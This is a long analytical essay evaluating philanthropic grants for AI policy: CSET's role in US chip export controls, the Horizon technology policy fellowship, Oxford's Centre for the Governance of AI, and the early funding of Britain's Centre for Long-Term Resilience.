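Critics fear the controls convinced China's leaders that they could not rely on foreign chips. CSIS, which generally thought the rules well designed, described them as "strangling with an intent to kill". Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official at CNAS, told the New York Times Magazine that Chinese leaders could previously choose how self-reliant to be, but "we've removed choice" (Palmer 2023, *‘An Act of War’*). If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the United States will lose its leverage over Chinese AI for good.

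But China began this effort before 2022. Khan had already counted about $15 billion a year in Chinese chip subsidies, which he cited as a reason for controls. Chinese companies had also been buying far more foreign equipment than they needed because they expected restrictions. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway. According to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, China's first public reactions were mild: complaints in diplomatic meetings, a case at the World Trade Organization, and reported plans for more subsidies.

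China later retaliated more strongly. Khan had warned that it might limit exports of rare earths and of gallium, a metal that some specialised chips require. He rated the gallium risk as moderate and noted that China had not yet restricted exports much in response to American controls. In 2023 China began to require licences for gallium exports, and The Wire China describes a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted more and more critical minerals. Khan identified the right materials but underestimated how far China would go. He had thought that joint controls with allies and continued sales of chips for civilian use would lower the risk of retaliation, but the United States began with neither.

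### Washington changes course

The controls that both sides were arguing about in 2023 have since changed. In January 2025, near the end of his term, Biden issued limits on AI chip sales to most of the world. President Trump withdrew them in May. He had already stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but he let those sales resume that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this angered security experts in Washington. In January 2026 BIS went further and moved the much more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (The Monexus, 2026). Trump had said the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. *How Biden Tried to Stop China From Winning the AI Arms Race* (Beccia, 2026) describes the change from Biden to Trump as a shift from blocking sales to charging for them.

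Few people expected this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* had taken the early signs to mean that Trump was expanding the controls. Sullivan was also surprised. He thought Trump had backed down on part of the controls because China retaliated hard against them.

Trump's policy of selling China good chips while withholding the equipment to make them is in one respect closer to Khan's 2021 plan than Biden's policy was. But Khan wanted to refuse buyers with ties to the Chinese state or military and to track where AI chips went. Whether the new policy does that depends on how carefully BIS examines each application.

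### Talks with Beijing

The controls have not ended any chance of cooperating with China on AI safety, which was the remaining fear. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a history of Biden's China policy, covers relations between the two governments from the first months after the rules to summits in November 2023 and November 2024. At the 2024 summit, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

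The subject became more prominent under Trump. By September 2026, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing development of the most advanced systems. They did not agree to that, but Axios reported that month that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After another meeting in November, Trump said both leaders saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

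The controls may even help in such negotiations. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's supplies to win a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat works only if the United States can withhold something China needs and would release it in return for an agreement. Sullivan's doctrine offered China no such exchange, and Trump's chip sales give away some of the leverage without getting an agreement in return.

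The case that the controls helped is slightly stronger than the case that they did harm. Much of the feared damage would have happened anyway or has not happened yet, because China was already trying to make its own chips and the two governments kept talking. But the main benefit depends on Americans using their lead to be careful, and anyone who doubts that they will can reasonably conclude that the controls did more harm than good. Because the controls are almost as likely to have done harm as good, CSET's modest share of the credit is weak evidence of whether $102 million was well spent.

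## Paying for policy fellows in Washington

CSET's difficulty in hiring led to another early bet. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the centre and led its research on the AI workforce, kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that such people were risky to hire. It was often easier to teach the basics of AI to someone from the policy world, and he knew of few programmes that taught policy to technical people. Open Philanthropy, which knew him through its support for CSET, agreed to try out a fellowship.

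The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship took its first applications in 2021. Zwetsloot ran it as a consultant because he had never managed a non-profit and had no legal entity to receive the money. In 2022 he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the programme. CSET's founding grant therefore deserves some credit for whatever the fellowship achieved.

### From application to placement

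Open Philanthropy's fellowship recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology, teaches them how Washington works, and pays them while they work there. In *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), Open Philanthropy said it would give more weight to personality and communication than to knowledge. Fellows can learn the committee structure of Congress more easily than they can change how they get on with colleagues. Open Philanthropy also defined expertise loosely, so a job in health technology could count even if the applicant had never built an AI system.

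Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the fellowship's second round, in 2022. Outside advisers helped judge the applicants, who sent a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay. Finalists chose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Those on the executive and think-tank tracks trained for seven to ten hours a week over ten weeks while continuing to work or study. They covered writing, policy analysis and how government works, and finished with a weekend in Washington. Finalists on the congressional track moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation.

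Finalists then had to find a host. The programme's staff suggested offices, made introductions and coached them for interviews, but did not guarantee a placement. Anyone on the executive or think-tank track who found no host within two months of training had to leave the programme. Successful finalists became fellows for six months if they were recent graduates and for a year otherwise, and could be given a second term. The host decided what the fellow worked on.

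Horizon has kept most of this design. Its selection process for the 2027 cohort includes interviews, reference checks and a short paid test, according to the call for applicants carried in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Most fellows receive more than one offer from hosts.

The host gets the fellow's work without paying a salary. In the first round, Open Philanthropy made grants to the fellows and to some of their hosts. Horizon now pays the fellows. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress as well as in federal agencies.

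### The price of a fellow

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $2.9 million for the first cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow. At the rates it advertised for the following round, a mid-career fellow would receive at most $126,000 in the first year: a $105,000 stipend, $15,000 for health care, and up to $3,000 each for moving and professional development. If the first cohort's rates were similar, at least a third of the money went to other expenses, such as recruiting, training and grants to hosts. Second terms probably cost extra, since a spokesman told Politico that the funder's later spending would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend.

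At that price, the $55 million that founded CSET would have paid for about 287 fellows.

Zwetsloot kept salaries well below what technology companies pay, partly because higher pay might have attracted people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. Horizon has since raised the standard salary to $130,000 and added a senior grade at $190,000 or more for people with about 12 years' experience.

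The programme's budget has also grown. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tax records in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show another $10.9 million in 2024 from two charities that pass on other people's donations. Dividing these sums by the number of fellows would overstate the current cost per fellow, because Horizon also runs workshops, a careers website and other programmes, and may spend a gift over several years.

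### Buying people without choosing a policy

A fellowship appeals to a funder that doesn't know which policies to support, because it pays for trained people and leaves the policy decisions to their employers. It also spreads the risk. The case for CSET depended on one director, whereas the first 15 fellows went to 12 different hosts. Stopping is easier too, since a fellowship ends after a year or two and a think tank is meant to last.

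Open Philanthropy defined success broadly. It hoped that some fellows would stay in policy work, but it also saw value in those who found government did not suit them and moved to a technology company or an effective altruist organisation with a better understanding of how policy is made. That is a reasonable view of careers, but an evaluator who counted all of these outcomes as successes would have almost no way to recognise failure.

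The programme was less neutral in choosing fellows than it was about policy. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's list of the main things it would look for in applicants began with "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In a fellowship document from August 2022, which Politico later quoted, the programme still welcomed applicants who shared the funder's concern with catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. In 2023 Zwetsloot told Politico that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon existed.

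Zwetsloot's denial may well be true of Horizon in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 criteria. An applicant who thought catastrophic risk was a distraction from more pressing harms would have struggled to show "alignment" with a longtermist funder. The criteria were not a test of belief, since a person can share an interest in catastrophic risk without believing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. But the first cohort was probably more sympathetic to Open Philanthropy's concerns than a group chosen for expertise alone would have been.

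The fellows' motives mattered more because Open Philanthropy had no clear goals of its own and had to rely on the fellows to work out later what was worth doing. This uncertainty made the fellowship attractive but also hard to run as a neutral service. Fellows who shared a concern could still favor different policies, since the field's veterans agreed on little.

Horizon has moved towards neutrality. In its call for 2027, it asks for expertise, ability and a suitable attitude, and does not mention the funder's priorities. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the programme, reports that some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation. Still, critics told Politico that a funder with views on AI policy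 should not pay the people who help write it.

The funder has little control over what fellows do. If a senator wants to restrict chip exports, a capable fellow will help do it, whether or not that makes AI safer. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow did work "supporting export controls" for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied such controls at BIS, the bureau that writes them. The funder did not choose the policy in either case, but its money strengthened one side of a debate among people who share its aims.

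### Where the fellows went

Ten members of the 2022 cohort went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record. The agency posts were at the Pentagon, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. One of the think-tank fellows joined CSET, which Open Philanthropy already funded.

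Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Excluding the first 15 fellows, the cohorts of 2023 to 2025 averaged about 22 each. Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far.

Fellows reached important offices quickly. In October 2023, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, though Todd Young's worked mainly on biotechnology. By November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. If that count is complete, fewer than a fifth of the fellows had worked in Congress.

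Most alumni have stayed in the field. When Horizon had placed a little over 50 people, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, but that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. By July 2026, Horizon reported that over 90 per cent of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That figure combines government jobs with other policy jobs, so a fellow who starts at a think tank and stays there could count as a success without ever having worked for the government.

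There is little evidence that fellows affected legislation. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee's AI fellow, whom it later hired, had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. That law passed in August 2022, within months of the first fellows' arrival, so much of this work may have come after the vote. Two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, but that is weak evidence of influence. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, was helping with his plan to license AI companies.

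The most suggestive case is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025 after hosting a Horizon fellow, and senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the Act. An evaluator could find out by interviewing the staff who drafted it.

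The clearest example of useful work came from one of the first fellows, who helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. The work had nothing to do with AI, but it was in a new office that, according to Zwetsloot, might otherwise have had trouble finding staff.

### Older programmes

Fellowships for technical people existed in Washington long before Open Philanthropy's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run one since 1973, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). AAAS fellows spend a year in the federal government. TechCongress has sent technologists to congressional offices and committees since 2015.

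| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon and its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 1973 | 2015 | 2022 |
| Recent class | 281 (2024–25) | 15 (2026) | 35 (2026) |
| Total | 4,645 alumni | Nearly 140 placed | More than 80 placed before the 2026 cohort |
| Later careers, as reported by the programme | "Many" remain in policy | Over two-thirds stay in the public sector | Over 90 per cent take full-time policy or government jobs |

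The AAAS totals come from AAAS's *Program History*, and the TechCongress totals come from Aleena Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026). A single AAAS class is more than twice the size of all Horizon's cohorts combined, so Open Philanthropy did not create the first route into government.

Horizon's career figure includes think-tank jobs, while TechCongress' covers only the public sector, so the two figures do not show that Horizon keeps more people in government. On a stricter measure, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or about 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. A similar count from Horizon would be more informative than its 90 per cent figure. FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study that found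 three other technology fellowships needed to do more to keep their graduates in government.

TechCongress took almost the opposite approach to funders and beliefs. It says it avoids candidates with narrow policy aims, accepts no corporate money and gets no more than a fifth of its budget from any one funder. One funder is the Ford Foundation, whose *Techcongress Foundation* records a grant of $615,000 in 2023. TechCongress also claims more for its fellows than the evidence supports for Horizon's. Its *Our Impact* credits them with "driving enactment" of the law that bans imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. The first claim warrants scepticism, as does any grantee's account of its own success, because many people wanted that law.

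Open Philanthropy could have paid AAAS and TechCongress to take more fellows, but those programmes place people in government, so this would not have helped the ten members of its first cohort who went to think tanks. The case for a separate programme is weaker for the other five. It depends on Open Philanthropy's ability to find people with a particular interest in AI or biosecurity, and selecting for that interest also exposed it to the charge of choosing fellows for their views.

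The programmes have since become connected. In January 2026, Horizon's and TechCongress's fellows toured Capitol Hill together and attended an event with congressional staff (TechCongress, 2026). Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. An evaluator who compared Horizon with either programme would therefore be comparing it partly with something it had funded.

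### Following the finalists who missed out

Rejected finalists would make a better comparison, because they wanted the same careers and nearly got the same help. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, made this comparison for four other American public-service fellowships. They used public professional profiles to trace the job histories of 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts, then compared how each group's employment changed after the fellowship. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that existed beforehand and would have stayed the same without the fellowship.

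Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed over time but lasted for at least eight years after the fellowship began. But 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. A fellowship can therefore have a large effect even if many of the fellows who enter government would have done so without it.

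If Horizon's effect were also 30 points, the first cohort would have brought between four and five additional people into policy careers, at about $640,000 each. If the effect were 10 points, each additional person would have cost $1.9 million. Neither figure includes the value of the fellows' work during their placements, which may be worth a good deal to a small office with no other technical staff. The true effect could be larger than 30 points, because AI specialists have well-paid alternatives and fewer might enter government without help. It could also be smaller, because Horizon's rejected finalists can apply to AAAS or TechCongress.

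Horizon now has enough alumni to test whether its fellowship has a large effect on who gets policy jobs. Suppose it compared 80 fellows with 80 finalists, and 90 per cent of the fellows but only 60 per cent of the finalists had policy jobs. The margin of error on that 30-point gap would be about 13 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would require more cohorts. The study should count government jobs separately from think-tank jobs, use the same follow-up date for everyone, and include finalists who completed the training but found no host. The researchers would also have to allow for the possibility that the selectors chose people who had better prospects than their earlier careers suggested.

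Career records cannot show whether a fellow changed what an office did. To estimate this, an evaluator could compare the AI bills, letters and hearings of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that fellows turned down. Some offices must have been turned down, since most fellows have a choice of hosts. The comparison would give only a rough measure of influence, because fellows probably choose the offices that are already most active on AI. Interviews with the offices that were turned down would also show whether they hired someone else to do the work, which would reduce the credit due to the fellowship.

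## Building an academic field: the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford

In 2017 hardly any academics studied how societies should govern advanced AI. A programme like Horizon, which places people who already know a good deal about AI or biotechnology, would have had few experts to place. That year Open Philanthropy began funding Allan Dafoe to build the field. His research group grew into GovAI, which took in 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025, nearly twice as many as Horizon had placed by early 2026.

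### Into Oxford and out again

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale when the $299,320 arrived in July 2017. It came as two gifts, which Good Ventures says paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and the salary, relocation and insurance costs of a year's work in Oxford. Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* records a separate recommended grant of $276,000 to Dafoe at Yale. The project's summary argued that avoiding the worst risks of AI would take institutions that did not yet exist, and that very little academic work had addressed this problem. Since two donors backed the same person, some of the research would probably have begun without Open Philanthropy.

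In Oxford, Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects. In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) dates the launch of Dafoe's programme to 2017, though GovAI now dates its start to 2016. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added £323,646, about $430,000. Dafoe published a research agenda that year, and Sandberg credits the agenda and the programme with giving the field "a name, a plan, and a home".

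The small early team included Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, and Jade Leung, who later advised a British prime minister. Carrick Flynn, who arrived with a Yale law degree, volunteered for menial office tasks and later wrote one of CSET's first papers on chip controls.

The $450,000 grant of May 2020 went to the group through an American charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, the grant would pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

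By then the governance group was becoming the institute's largest team. It left the university in 2021 to escape restrictions that, according to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed. Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted effective altruist projects, became its fiscal sponsor, receiving GovAI's donations and doing its legal and administrative work. GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024 and set up its own non-profit companies in the United States and Britain. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, left the board then.

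### The institute that stayed

The rest of the Future of Humanity Institute stayed in the faculty and closed on 16 April 2024. Open Philanthropy had given it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 money came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it went unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the institute's closing statement.

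Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

Sandberg, who worked at the institute, warns that the history is not unbiased. The university called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution, but the faculty's side of the story is largely missing. The institute's own people do not blame only the faculty. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, a summary of the final report, lists as one lesson that more effort on university politics might have prevented the closure. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a comparison of the institute to a fish that outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours.

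Universities may still be a good place for this work, despite the institute's closure. CSET has spent more than seven years at Georgetown on a far larger budget. Oxford's reputation also helped Dafoe's group at the start, when few people had heard of the subject. But a large grant could not protect the institute once somebody else controlled its hiring. Before making such a grant, a funder should find out who approves appointments and how long approval takes, and get the university to agree in writing that unspent money can follow the team if it leaves.

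The freeze is also relevant to whether Open Philanthropy gave GovAI too little at the time. A much larger grant might also have gone unspent while the group depended on the faculty to hire people.

### How Dafoe thought research would help

Dafoe set out two accounts of the value of this research in a 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. In one, research prepares for the time when a company executive, a general or a head of government will have to make an important choice about AI. Whether they choose well depends partly on what exists by then: technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks among rivals, and competent advisers whom the decision-maker trusts. Dafoe called these assets, and thought researchers could build them years ahead without knowing what the decision would be.

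The other account is that funding research is valuable because it develops researchers. Even a paper that answers its question badly, or answers one that nobody in government ever asks, may be worth funding because its author gains expertise, a reputation and contacts. When an unforeseen problem arises, someone in the field will then have worked on something similar.

These ideas suited a funder that was unsure of its strategy. In 2020, Open Philanthropy cited GovAI as an example of both field-building and research into which goals to pursue.

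The two accounts need different tests. If research is meant to prepare for decisions, an evaluator can pick a decision and check whether the people making it used the research or consulted the researchers. The field-building account is harder to prove wrong, because a funder can excuse almost any unread paper as training. One test is whether the researchers went on to do better or more useful work than similar people without that training.

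Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI abilities corrected several common misconceptions about competition between China and the US. Ding now teaches political science at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Other early work had less bearing on decisions officials had to make. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits widely. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology.

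### Three months, a year, a job

GovAI trains people in two stages, and they can enter at either one. The first is the Seasonal Fellowship, which lasts three months. Each fellow chooses a research project and carries it out under a supervisor, attends seminars, questions visiting experts and meets people who work in the field. The strongest researchers can apply for the second stage, a year as a Research Scholar. Scholars have more freedom and sometimes spend part of the year in a government department or the OECD. They then join GovAI's permanent staff or take a job elsewhere.

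The fellowship began with four people and very little structure. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) credits Emma Bluemke, then research manager, with turning it into an organised programme. The table shows its growth, drawing on that report, *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Fellows | Applicants for fellowships | Research Scholars | GovAI's total spending |
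|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 13, including early 2024 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 36 (37 planned) | 9,700 | 14 | $6.1 million |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 15 | $11.9 million |
| 2026 (plan) | About 100 | Not given | 18–20 | Not given |

The director's introduction to the latest report gives 74 fellows for 2025, but the training section gives 81, which matches the 125 per cent growth it reports. Scholars whose stay spanned two calendar years may appear in two rows.

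Applications to GovAI grew more than fourteenfold in the year after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. GovAI cannot have caused most of that growth, but it already had a working programme when the applicants arrived. It still did not offer more than 40 places a year until 2025, because each fellow needs a supervisor and there were few experienced people to ask.

The programme has moved closer to government over time. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington that October. For 2026 it planned a part-time course for congressional and executive-branch staff, and a trial fellowship for people who want to work in communications, operations or fundraising instead of research.

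### Where they went

Lennart Heim's career follows the route most closely. Heim joined a winter fellowship, became a scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was a leading specialist in regulating AI through computing power. Heim then left to lead a team at RAND, the research institute that CSET's founder runs, and also became a professor at its graduate school. GovAI calls Heim an advertisement for its training, so this is its best case rather than a typical one. It is still a good case, because Heim had limited experience before the fellowship and little to offer an employer in this field.

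Others stayed in policy research. Elizabeth Seger, a former scholar, moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, according to GovAI's list of affiliates. John Halstead went from scholar to permanent researcher and now leads the GovAI team that studies how people might misuse advanced AI. By 2024, one of the first group of scholars had started an organisation that arranges talks between American and Chinese researchers.

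Fellows have taken jobs at Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the European Union's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. The most senior official with a GovAI background is Leung, who by November 2025 was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. She worked on the Oxford programme before the fellowship existed and later at OpenAI, so an evaluator who counted only graduates of the training programmes would miss her.

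Many GovAI alumni have gone to AI companies. Fellows have joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bluemke went to Anthropic. So did Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation and became chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021.

A funder worried about catastrophe could welcome alumni joining AI companies, since companies make many of the most important safety decisions before any official hears of them, and Leung's career suggests that people can come back. But the field loses critics who can speak freely, and some of its best-informed members gain a salary, and often shares, that depend on the company's success. A head count cannot show whether these moves are good overall, because someone who writes a company's safety rules and someone who lobbies against regulation could both appear as "working in AI governance". It would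 help to know what the alumni do at the companies.

### What the alumni figures are worth

GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The others are mostly in graduate study, temporary posts or different fields. This measure is stricter than Horizon's because GovAI doesn't count temporary jobs or technical work on AI safety.

But this is still a count of careers, with no comparison group. Suppose that 40 per cent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place found similar jobs anyway. A class of 81 fellows would then have added about 16 people to the field, not 49. GovAI also surveyed its alumni, but like the MATS survey, this relied on self-assessment. On average, alumni estimated that three months in the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by half.

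Growing competition makes the figures harder to interpret. GovAI accepted roughly one applicant in 28 in 2023 and one in 222 in 2025. As a programme becomes more selective, its graduates' careers should look better even if the training stays the same, because more of the people it chooses would have done well anyway. In 2022, someone who missed one of the 12 places also had few other ways into the field, so the early fellowships may have made more difference per person than the later ones, even though their graduates went to fewer famous employers.

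GovAI could find out by adding the applicants it nearly accepted to the database it has built of its alumni's careers. With about 140 fellows from 2023 to 2025 and as many near misses, a difference of 20 percentage points would show clearly, but a difference of five would not.

### Papers that reached officials

GovAI's best-known policy paper is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), led by Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the centre. It gave three reasons why the most capable AI models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse often fail, and models spread quickly once released. It also proposed initial safety standards and considered giving regulators powers to enforce them, including through licences.

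GovAI notes that the paper was soon cited in testimony to both houses of Congress and in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. These uses are real but closely connected. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the Senate testimony and also chaired the international report, and two GovAI researchers helped write the report's 2025 edition. A witness's citation also shows what persuaded the witness, but not whether it persuaded the senators.

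California, New York and the European Union have since placed legal duties on developers of the most advanced models. These laws have the same target as the paper, but none requires a licence. The Centre also shares credit for the paper, whose 24 authors included people then working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their involvement probably made the proposals more practical, and it also gave companies a say in the case for regulating them.

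The research on computing power, or "compute", has a more complicated record. It builds on the idea that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern. Heim and Janet Egan proposed that cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, check the identity of anyone renting enough to train a very powerful model, much as banks must do with their customers.

GovAI reported in 2024 that the American government was exploring such measures. But the official document it links to is a presidential order from January 2021, more than two years older than the paper. CSET's Saif Khan also recommended vetting large cloud purchases that month. Heim and Egan may have helped officials apply the idea to AI, but they did not introduce it to the government.

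GovAI also says that Seger and colleagues' study of open-source AI models (which anyone can download and alter) became the basis of an OECD report and came up in the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. That would be useful evidence if the negotiators confirmed it.

The firmest evidence of influence is that Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act. A formal role in writing the guidance is clearer evidence than a citation. It is also close to what Dafoe had in mind, since Anderljung had spent years becoming the sort of expert whom officials would ask. But several other people shared the drafting, and if Anderljung had declined, the European Commission would have found someone else, perhaps with less knowledge of the most advanced models.

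GovAI's recent research is more technical than its early papers. In December 2025, Luca Righetti estimated how much AI might increase the risk of bioterrorism. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them to plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty. A regulator setting a safety threshold could use even a rough estimate like this more readily than a history of the Baruch Plan.

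### GovAI's price and CSET's

By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed about $102 million to CSET and $3.7 million to Dafoe and GovAI, a ratio of 27 to 1. The gap later narrowed. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025 adds up to $13 million. Adding the funding from 2017 and 2018 and the $2.8 million in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* brings the total to at least $16.5 million, about a sixth of CSET's. An award in May 2025 would raise it further.

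The early ratio makes GovAI look cheaper than it was. The Future of Humanity Institute supplied offices, colleagues and administrators, and part of Open Philanthropy's separate support for the institute must have benefited GovAI, its largest team. Most of the results GovAI can cite also came after 2022 and depended on later funding, including $3 million in May 2023. In 2025 GovAI spent $11.9 million, not far below the average of $14.6 million a year that CSET had received from its main funder.

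CSET and GovAI also did different jobs. Funding for CSET yielded datasets, translations and quick access to officials in Washington, while GovAI acknowledged that as late as 2024 it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers. GovAI was better value for a funder that wanted more people thinking about the most advanced AI. Dividing its entire 2025 budget by its number of fellows gives about $147,000 each, and the true cost per fellow must be far lower because the budget also covered all its research and a new London office. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had paid $191,000 for a year-long place in Washington.

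This doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy should have given Dafoe the $55 million in 2019. The group had a handful of researchers, no organisation of its own and a host that was about to stop hiring. A more realistic alternative was to pay for the group's move out of Oxford a year or two earlier, so that it could have been training dozens of people, instead of 12, before ChatGPT appeared.

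## Groundwork in British policy: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge were studying the dangers of advanced AI years before most British ministers had heard of those dangers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) set out to connect the two groups. It had a staff of two until December 2021. By June 2022, the British government had acknowledged extreme risks from AI in two official strategies. It is hard to establish how much CLTR contributed to this, partly because the people who advised the government through CLTR also did so in other ways.

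Both founders came from government, where Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser in the office of the international development secretary and Sophie Dannreuther a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of ministries. They first called their organisation Alpenglow and had renamed it the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) by spring 2021. Its *About* page explains that immediate political problems constantly draw policymakers away from slower and larger ones. CLTR offered to be the "extra hands" that officials lacked.

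### Who paid

Most of the early money came from Jaan Tallinn, not Open Philanthropy, which has no grant on record before August 2024. After Tallinn's $1,013,000 in the first half of 2021, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $885,000 for the second half, and Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists another $908,000, bringing the total to $2,806,000.

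EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* adds two gifts from CLTR's annual report for 2022: $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and more than £1 million from another private foundation. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects connected with effective altruism, gave $100,000 in April 2021. Together these sources gave about $4.2 million, and CSET had received about 24 times as much by then. Roughly two-thirds of CLTR's total came from Tallinn, so it did not depend on Open Philanthropy but would have struggled without him.

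The EA Infrastructure Fund, an early donor, wrote in its *May 2021* (2021) that it was pleased with CLTR's contacts among researchers and policymakers. Its main worry was that research on the long-term future might not yield enough specific recommendations for CLTR to pass on. The lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser described was a problem for advisers as well as funders, since advisers who get a minister's attention need specific policies to recommend.

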